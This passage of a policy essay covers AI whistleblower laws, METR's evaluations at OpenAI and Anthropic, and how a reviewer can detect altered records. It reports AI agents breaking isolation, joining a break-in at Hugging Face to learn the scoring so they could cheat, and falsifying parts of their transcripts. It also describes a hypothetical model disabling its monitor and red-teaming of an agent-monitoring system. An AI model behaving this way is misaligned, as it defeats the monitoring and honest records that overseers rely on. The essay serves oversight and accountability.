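Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to remind staff of their rights. Companies that don't post a notice must remind covered employees at least once a year. These reminders may help even where the protection is weak, because an engineer who has read the list of recipients is less likely to take her warning to someone the law doesn't cover.

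### Article 87 and the EU reporting tool

Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the whistleblower protections of the EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. They have covered such reports since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities also began enforcing the Act.

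The Directive protects more people than SB 53 does. It covers anyone in a professional relationship with a company under the Act, if EU law governs the relationship, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. A contractor in Dublin would qualify without having to show a risk of 50 deaths. The website's example is an employee who reports that a powerful general-purpose model has inadequate cybersecurity.

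But a report has to concern an infringement of the Act. According to its text in AGORA, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The San Francisco engineer's warning was about a laboratory test. If the model was unreleased, the company could argue that the Act did not apply and that her Dublin colleague therefore had no infringement to report. If Europeans were already using it, the poorly isolated test might show that the company was not protecting the model properly.

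The AI Office also runs an online reporting tool. People professionally connected to a provider can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning the person's identity, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether the case falls within its remit. It promises to report on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An engineer in California could send a report, but she probably couldn't use EU law to challenge a dismissal there.

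### The proposed federal law

No federal law specifically protects people who report dangers at AI companies. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which the Senate referred to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors in any role. They could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to act, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress.

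The bill would protect three kinds of information:

- A breach of federal law connected with AI.
- A security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.
- A failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The second item would cover the San Francisco engineer if outsiders could use the open route to copy the model. If the only danger was that the model might get out, she would need the third, but on Monday morning her manager had not yet had a chance to respond. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to the third item's wording because an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. An employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. They recommend deleting the response requirement,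 which has no precedent in federal whistleblower law.

They also point out that the bill does not cover breaches of state law. An employee who told a federal agency that her employer had broken SB 53 would get federal protection only if the same facts showed a breach of federal law or fitted one of the other two categories. The bill also leaves out most staff of outside evaluators, because they work for the evaluator and often the developer does not pay them. These staff may be the first to notice that a developer has reported only its favourable test results.

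An employee who won her case could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. She would first file a complaint with the Labor Department, and could take the case to federal court, with a jury, if the department had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

An engineer on $300,000 a year who wins her case after a year out of work would get $600,000 in back pay. If the dismissal also cost her $2 million in shares she had not yet earned, she might recover none of their value, because the bill does not mention equity and, according to Gitau and colleagues, court decisions on unearned shares are unsettled. An executive at a company that pays largely in shares could therefore still impose a large financial loss on a dissenter by forcing her out.

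Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and no later vote was known at the start of December. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

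Another federal bill could weaken SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill does not list whistleblower protection, but one of SB 53's two grounds for protection is a breach of its transparency rules. If Congress displaced those rules, many employees would be left with only the other ground, catastrophic danger, which is much harder to meet. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, circulated a plan that would let stricter state laws stand, but no bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

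### Must anyone keep the objection?

All these laws protect a person. A developer could obey them, treat the engineer well, and still delete her message.

SB 53 has one explicit rule on keeping documents. When a developer publishes a required document, such as a safety report, it may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original text for five years. The rule does not cover results that were never in the document, so a company has stricter duties when it redacts a result than when it omits one. If the invented company had included the figure of 19 in its report and redacted it, it would have had to keep the original text until 2031. Somebody left the figure out of the draft, so the rule did not apply.

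The ban on false statements partly fills this gap. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large one may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation for a large developer. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the size threshold and a far smaller share for the leading ones.

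A statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances is exempt. Such a case could depend on whether the original objection reached the person who wrote the safety report. If he had read "With an hour per task it solved 19, not 4", he would struggle to show that publishing only the 4 was reasonable. He would have a better defence if he had read only the committee's "minor caveats on method". A company therefore takes on some legal risk by letting objections reach the people who write its reports, although a court might also ask whether it was reasonable not to enquire.

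Under 18 U.S.C. § 1519, it is a federal crime to knowingly alter, destroy, conceal or falsify a record with intent to obstruct or influence an investigation or other matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The section also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" an investigation, so it can apply before one has begun.

The intent that section 1519 requires is hard to prove. A manager who shortens an engineer's warning because the committee likes short papers has not committed this crime, but he may well have if he shortens it because he heard that a federal agency wants the file. Deleting the warning to keep it from California's attorney general would fall outside section 1519 unless a federal matter was also involved, though state law has its own offence of destroying evidence. Section 1519 punishes tampering with records but does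 not require a company to write anything down.

The EU comes closest to requiring a company to preserve an objection. Article 18 of the Whistleblowing Directive requires member states to make companies keep a record of every report they receive through their formal channels, for as long as is necessary and proportionate. If someone reports in a meeting and the company takes minutes, it must let that person check, correct and sign them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar procedure. Article 18 does not cover remarks in a team's chat, and the Directive's confidentiality provisions restrict who may see the record.

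### Illinois audits and the White House Accord

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York does, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Its whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law has the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's and applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use.

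Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the exercise as a compliance audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access, on reporting, and on keeping and publishing the results, but does not mention staff objections. An auditor checking whether a company isolated its tests, as it promised in its framework, might come across the engineer's warning in the test records. If the company had kept only the committee's minutes, the auditor would find nothing to follow up. If a developer promised in its framework to record every safety objection and the response to it, the auditor would have a reason to ask for all of them, but that promise would be voluntary.

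None of the three American measures (SB 53, the Illinois law as these summaries describe it, and the federal bill) expressly requires a developer to keep a staff objection in its author's words and show it to an outside auditor. The closest provision is SB 53's quarterly report, which goes only to the developer's directors.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Illinois will require similar measures, but those in the Accord could arrive sooner. Because the Accord is voluntary, no attorney general can fine a company that ignores it, and an employee could not sue under it if the company punished them for talking to the auditor. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants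 AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals showed the danger of this approach. His job is helping AI whistleblowers, and the reasons for the dismissals are still in dispute.

If a signatory copied the Accord's terms into the framework it publishes in California, it would be legally required to comply with them, and its risk staff could report a breach to the attorney general. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against copying them.

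### Arguments for a narrow law

A detailed warning about a badly isolated test also shows attackers how to break in. Each additional person who may lawfully receive such a warning could leak it, and a competitor could use it to learn how a model works. SB 53 addresses these risks by sending reports to officials and exempting them from public records requests. The attorney general must also strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing the reports with other parts of government.

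California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A high threshold for harm helps the attorney general focus on disasters, since an office that received every minor complaint about a chatbot might miss a report about a weapon. Limiting protection to risk staff also makes some sense, because they can usually tell a real hazard from a misunderstood log file.

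Secrecy does little to justify excluding contractors from protection, though it is a good reason to limit who can receive reports. A contractor who found the open route to the internet already knows the secret, and protecting her report to the attorney general would not reveal it to anyone else. Federal law has applied the same principle to trade secrets since 2016, when the Defend Trade Secrets Act gave individuals, including contractors, immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not stop a company from ending her contract.

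Gitau and colleagues would extend the federal bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, including outside evaluators. They would also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. This group is largely the same as Sayidali and colleagues, and both campaign for stronger protection, so their agreement is not independent support. The case for covering evaluators is still persuasive, because people hired to find faults should be able to report them.

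Legal protection for outside evaluators who report to regulators could lead developers to show them less. Evaluators mostly see what developers agree to show them, and a company worried about such reports might restrict access so much that the harm outweighs the benefit of the protection. A law that also required developers to give evaluators access would avoid this problem. Illinois will require developers to admit auditors from 2028.

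## What METR was allowed to see and publish at OpenAI and Anthropic

Illinois will start requiring audits of AI developers in 2028. Until then, American developers mostly decide which outsiders may examine their records and what those outsiders may publish.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026. OpenAI invited it to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents. Anthropic let it study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had much more time and a wider range of data at Anthropic, but the company then removed most of the best evidence from the public version of the report.

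### Six days at OpenAI

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could cheat. These findings come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

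Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them as a contractor. They planned one visit to OpenAI's premises but made three, totaling six days.

| Dates in 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | The visit originally planned |
| 5 and 6 August | To ask how OpenAI had put the data together, and run more experiments |
| 15 and 16 August | To work through a fuller set of transcripts |

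OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they raised problems with the data in private reports. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI later dismissed, had complained inside the company that METR would get too little access, but it is not known whether his complaint contributed to the extra visits. The extra visits improved the report. On the third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word in many of the agents' messages, was the name of an agent and not a stage in a project, as they had thought.

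They worked mainly from a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. The transcripts were extremely long, and three people would each have had to read about 72 a day to finish them in those six days. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also warned that their data missed a small fraction of the activity. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record.

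METR took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. In a funding update that August, METR said donors had promised it about $71 million in the previous six months. The credits were worth about 0.6% of that. A developer could harm METR far more by refusing it access than by refusing it credits.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost every transcript dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how the company ran its investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat.

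The investigators therefore had to explain what the agents did, but not why OpenAI failed to stop them. Staff warnings would matter most in explaining that failure. For example, the two employees' emails about poor monitoring did not become public until a month after METR's report, and even a well-run inquiry with this scope could have missed them.

OpenAI wrote its own report on the incident, partly informed by METR's work. The investigators did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims, so their involvement is not an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

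### What OpenAI could cut

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and the two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction.

The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only 30. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. It gave intellectual property as the reason. That is plausible for the raw reasoning, since a competitor could study it for clues about how OpenAI trains its models.

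Changes of emphasis are much harder to see. OpenAI also sent comments, and the investigators responded by correcting the report and editing its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. These edits recall those at Google, where lawyers made authors change "dangers" to "risks", although Wijk and colleagues do not describe theirs as compulsory. Without the earlier draft, readers can't tell what changed or whether the changes made the report more accurate.

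The investigators wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this affected their judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. An evaluator that publishes every embarrassing detail may never be invited back, but always protecting its access would make it of little use to the public.

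It would help if evaluators published more than one version of their work. After examining Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) released two versions of its review, with an appendix on how they differed.

### What a redaction summary statement tells a reader

METR begins some of its reports with a short redaction summary statement on whether a company's redactions removed anything important to METR's conclusions. For the Hugging Face report, METR wrote that OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

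The word "additional" matters because METR made an exception for anything "explicitly noted" in the report. OpenAI could have made important cuts as long as the report mentions them, and a reader has to go through the whole report to find out whether it did.

METR used almost the same wording in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm there. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and METR wrote a private report for each company. According to a summary by METR, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control. In a single notice covering all four companies, METR stated that none had made an important cut that the text did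 not mention, but did not identify which had cut the most.

METR has sometimes listed what it left out of its reports. Lucas Sato of METR answered a question on the forum LessWrong about redactions in the 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. He said METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI, and that none of this had affected its conclusions. A list like this is more useful than an assurance alone, because readers who care about the interim report know to ask for it.

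These statements do have value. A reader who sees a black bar can't tell whether it covers a server's name or a disaster, whereas METR wrote the original text and knows. But METR can judge only what it has seen. Suppose METR had reviewed the invented company whose model solved 4 hacking tasks in the official test and 19 in the engineer's hour-long one:

| What the company does | Could METR truthfully write that no important information was missing through unmarked redactions? |
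|---|---|
| Cuts a server's name from METR's draft | Yes |
| Cuts the figure of 19 from METR's draft | Only if the published text mentions the cut |
| Never shows METR the hour-long test | Yes |
| Shows METR the test, but first deletes the engineer's complaint that the safety report ignored it | Yes |

In the last two rows, METR's statement would be true and reassuring because the company had removed the material before METR could write about it.

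A developer can also withhold evidence from the public without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had no specific redactions there that it wanted METR to comment on, but it had relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and published only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work for the company. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

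What counts as "important to our conclusions" also depends on what METR was asked to assess. If a manager tells an engineer by email to stop complaining, the company could cut that email from a report on how well a model can hack without affecting the conclusions, even though it would be central to a report on how the company treats objections.

After its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, METR wrote that its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review.

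### Anthropic's three tiers of access

In mid-October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried that publishing the findings could reveal trade secrets. One source said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Another, who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, said the companies and evaluators kept clashing because the information a company most wants to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to assess a risk.

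METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

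Anthropic is developing three tiers for its evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

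SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

An evaluator in the first tier is in a weak position because, if it found something alarming and Anthropic withheld approval, the public might never learn that the finding existed. In the third tier, the same finding would be published with some information missing, perhaps along with a public argument about the omission.

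How useful that is depends on how narrow the redactions are. Suppose METR wrote, "The model switched off its monitor in 12 of 200 tests, using a weakness in the logging software." Anthropic could reasonably cut the mention of the weakness, and readers would still learn how often the model switched off its monitor. If Anthropic also cut "12 of 200", they would learn only that it happened at least once. METR could publicly object to the second cut, but Reuters did not mention anyone who could settle the dispute.

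Anthropic does not show METR any customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. There is a good reason for each exclusion, but some of the excluded material is likely to contain safety objections. At OpenAI, Korbak and Mikita Balesni objected to designs in which a model writes down less of its reasoning. A similar objection at Anthropic would be largely about architecture, so METR might be unable to read the parts that explained the objection. An engineer's message to her team would not be privileged, but her request for legal advice about it and the reply probably would be.

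The reported terms also leave open whether METR can interview staff privately. An employee is unlikely to criticise a safety report in front of the manager who approved it. Speaking privately would still be risky, because California's SB 53 does not protect reports to outside evaluators. It would help if the company promised not to ask who said what, and METR could put that promise in its contract and publish it.

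Experts told Reuters that they also doubted the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, but the reported terms would not stop it from choosing a gentler evaluator next time.

### What Anthropic cut from the November assessment

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than expected. The project began well before Anthropic's October agreement to embed evaluators. Its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, whereas the October agreement allows only narrow redactions.

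METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. Long quotations from METR's report appear in a post by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) According to METR's summary, Anthropic supplied:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks;
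- figures on the computing power used in training and on how efficiently the company used it;
- the number of staff, and which of them were responsible for particular advances;
- counts of code written and spending on AI agents;
- internal surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them;
- internal documents on research that AI had done by itself.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of topics, which were fixed in advance and excluded particularly sensitive subjects. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR thought these two knew more about the subject than anyone else at the company, which made them very useful, but their involvement also meant that Anthropic's own staff helped produce the evidence from the beginning.

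METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

The access affected METR's estimate. In the system card for its model Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 times from the same kind of test scores because it could include models that Anthropic had not released. The access also let METR discount weak evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees using the best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them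 and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, along with the detailed description of which data METR had seen. In its redaction summary statement, METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment more than it considers ideal and cannot examine the evidence for themselves. A German translation of the statement, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, adds that METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and that it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The site is a weak source, but the translation agrees with Infobae's account where the two overlap.

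METR therefore controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic controlled the evidence behind them. Despite the redactions, Cotra, a METR employee who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, read the report and wrote publicly that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

The statement also makes METR's earlier ones more believable, because it shows that METR will publish an unfavourable one. Readers would learn nothing from a reassuring sentence that an evaluator published in every report.

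The redactions matter most for METR's forecast. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would halt progress in the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot tell what changed METR's mind, or whether one more document might have changed it again.

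Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence. thezvi reads METR as implying that it published only the case it was allowed to make, and that the full evidence is stronger. This may be right, but people who had seen all the evidence still could not agree on what it meant, so some of the redacted evidence may well count against METR's case.

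### The companies' case for confidentiality

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. He said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

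This is a stronger argument than the usual appeal to trade secrets, because it would apply even if Anthropic had no interest in profit. But it justifies redacting some kinds of evidence better than others. Suppose Anthropic had found a training technique that cut its costs by 30%. A description of the technique would help every competitor. The 30% figure alone would help them much less, though they would learn from it that such a saving was possible. The number of employees who thought a safety test inadequate would not help them at all. Outsiders cannot see the redacted pages, so they cannot tell how much of the material was of each kind.

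Anthropic also had a commercial reason for caution, because it was preparing that month to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such sale ever.

Sharing secrets with outsiders increases the risk of a leak, so METR takes elaborate precautions. METR (2026) describes giving each unreleased model a codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even among people who know which model it is. They call the developer "playful-panda lab". For each evaluation, they make a secret copy of their software that only the people working on it can open. But METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

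Without a right to redact, Anthropic might have shown METR much less. thezvi wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the report could not have appeared otherwise. The public would be worse off if evaluators could publish everything they saw but developers stopped showing them anything important.

A document can also be shown to a few people without being published. The blogger takes up the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report. Lawmakers could read it in a closed session without giving it to competitors. A second evaluator could also read the full version and publish only whether it agreed with METR. Either option would let more people see the secrets, and a subpoena might make the next company more careful about what it lets an evaluator write down.

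### Which removals could METR have noticed?

The two completed exercises and Anthropic's new arrangement differ in ways that matter for a missing objection:

| | OpenAI, Hugging Face inquiry | Anthropic, November assessment | Anthropic, embedded staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Six days on site in July and August | 11 weeks | No end date reported |
| Scope | Agents' behaviour, 26 June to 13 July | Speed of AI research and its causes | Risks, incidents and company practices |
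| Private interviews | None reported; staff answered questions | About 15 interviews; not reported whether they were private | Proposed by METR; not in the reported terms |
| Access to messages | Over 70,000 agent messages and files; no staff messages listed | Results of Slack polls; no general access to staff messages listed | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams, without privileged material |
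| Control of publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public beyond the terms of the work | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |

METR did not design either completed exercise to find deleted staff objections, but it could still have noticed some kinds of removal. For example, it would immediately see a cut to its own draft because it has the original.

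At OpenAI, the investigators also noticed that their transcripts were incomplete, and got more. If an agent had posted messages but had no transcript, they could have asked why. But the messages and transcripts only recorded what agents did, so someone could have deleted every complaint that OpenAI's employees wrote in July without leaving a gap in either.

At Anthropic, METR could compare published claims with internal figures, so it could tell that unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. The same kind of comparison could reveal that a company had left an unwelcome test result out of a safety report. METR would have needed both versions of an engineer's complaint about that result to discover that someone had reworded it, and because it was studying research speed, it had no particular reason to ask for them.

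Interviews offered the best chance of hearing about a deleted message, but METR held only about 15. If 20 of a company's 1,000 researchers knew about a deleted objection, an evaluator who interviewed 15 researchers at random would have about a 26% chance of meeting at least one of the 20. That person would then have to decide to mention it in a conversation about something else. METR spoke to key staff rather than a random sample, so its real chance could have been higher or lower.

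An outsider can sometimes confirm an objection without seeing it, by finding the same fault independently. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. This gives limited support to the two employees who had complained about monitoring months earlier. OpenAI may have changed the system in between, and a METR employee who spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several vulnerabilities.

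The six METR employees at Anthropic may read an objection before anybody removes it, an advantage neither inquiry had. If they had access to the channel where the invented engineer wrote "We can't publish this", they could learn about the 19 tasks whatever later happened to her message. Their access would help much less if she raised the problem only in a meeting, or if the only surviving discussion was with the company's lawyers.

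## How an outside reviewer can test whether a record was altered

To check whether a company's record of staff objections was altered, an outside reviewer needs something to compare it with, such as a copy that whoever altered the record forgot about or couldn't reach. Companies unintentionally create many such copies. They can also keep a log that makes later changes obvious, though this doesn't help with objections that nobody entered.

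### Copies that people forget about

Suppose a reviewer is investigating the invented case of the engineer who wrote, "With an hour per task it solved 19, not 4." The company gives the reviewer the committee's minutes, which mention only "minor caveats on method".

A reviewer can start with the version history of the draft safety report. Most shared-document systems keep earlier versions and record when each was saved and by which account. If the draft had a row with the figure 19 on Tuesday morning and no such row that evening, the reviewer knows what changed, roughly when, and whose account to ask about. A PDF export or a new file with the text pasted in doesn't include this history, so the reviewer should ask to see the document in the system where people wrote it.

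Metadata, the dates and names that software stores with a file, is easier to get but less reliable. A word processor usually takes the author's name from its settings, which may still name the laptop's previous owner. Copying a file can give it a new creation date. If the minutes of a March meeting are in a file created in September, someone may have rewritten them, or the company may just have moved its files to a new server. Anyone can also set a computer's clock back, so metadata is mostly useful for catching people who weren't expecting a check.

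An email leaves at least two copies, the sender's and the recipient's, and anyone who alters one has to change the other to hide it. Many mail servers also add a digital signature to messages that leave the company, and changing the signed text makes the signature invalid. Messages in a team's chat seldom have this protection, but they may survive in backups. If the chat system makes a backup every night and keeps it for 90 days, a reviewer who arrives within that period can restore the channel as it was on the evening the engineer posted the objection. On arrival, the reviewer should ask the company to stop overwriting its backups.

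Interviews can help a reviewer decide where to look. The reviewer should ask the engineer what she wrote before showing her the minutes, because people easily adopt the wording in front of them. Even if she only vaguely remembers "nineteen", the reviewer can search for that word.

### The deleted heart data in the Vioxx study

A well-documented example comes from medicine. In the VIGOR trial, 8,076 patients took either Merck's new painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) or an older drug, naproxen. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. The journal had received the manuscript on paper and on a diskette, but its editors worked only on paper. Nobody looked at the diskette until 5 October 2004, days after Merck withdrew Vioxx because of its heart risks, according to HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data* (2005).

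The diskette held several drafts. The first contained a blank table labelled "CV events", meaning heart attacks and other cardiovascular side effects, and the later drafts did not. Gregory Curfman, the journal's executive editor, confirmed that the software showed that a user listed as "Merck" had deleted data from the table two days before submission (Insurance Journal, 2006). That name suggests a company's copy of the software but doesn't identify a person.

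The editors did not realise how important the deletion was until 21 November 2005, when lawyers suing Merck questioned Curfman and produced a memo dated 5 July 2000. It showed that at least two authors had known about three further heart attacks, all among Vioxx patients, at least two weeks before they submitted their first revision. The editors had known about these heart attacks since 2001, when the US Food and Drug Administration published updated data, but had assumed that the authors learned of them too late to include them in the article.

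The regulator's data showed that the article was incomplete, the diskette showed that someone had made a cut, and the memo showed that some authors knew more than they published. No single source could have established all three facts.

Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, recalculated the risk of a heart attack with the three missing cases:

| Patients | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk on Vioxx (95% confidence interval) |
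|---|---|---|---|
| All, as first reported | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All, with the three cases | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| No medical reason to take aspirin, as first reported | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| No medical reason to take aspirin, with the three cases | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

Thomas Schnitzer, a co-author of the study, told Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that four times the risk and five times the risk are "essentially the same". That is reasonable for the whole trial, since the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. But all three missing patients belonged to the lower-risk group, who had no medical reason to take aspirin. Curfman and colleagues called the article's contrast between that group and the patients who did need aspirin misleading. The corrected figures still do not prove a higher risk in the lower-risk group,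 because the confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

Merck (2005) defended the article as a fair and accurate account of the results up to a cut-off date chosen in advance. Schnitzer explained that an independent monitoring board had stopped counting heart problems about two weeks before the trial stopped counting stomach problems. *Dispute over Vioxx study plays out in New England journal* (Kondro, 2006) reports that the researchers insisted they had followed the rules. Curfman replied that the article did not mention any such deadline and that the journal would have expected an update anyway. A reviewer could test Merck's defence by finding the document that set the cut-off and checking whether it predates the three heart attacks.

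Schnitzer said the deleted table had never contained any data, which conflicts with Curfman's description of what the software showed. An independent examination of the diskette might settle the disagreement.

HealthDay reported that Merck had deleted the three heart attacks before the authors submitted the study. Curfman and colleagues wrote only that the data submitted to the journal did not include the three heart attacks, and that the deletion on the diskette removed some of the other cardiovascular data mentioned in the memo. A reviewer who confuses omitted data with deleted data could accuse a company of a deletion that it can easily disprove.

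The journal had the diskette for more than four years before anyone opened it. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by asking for the original electronic files and examining them as soon as they arrive.

### Comparing published versions

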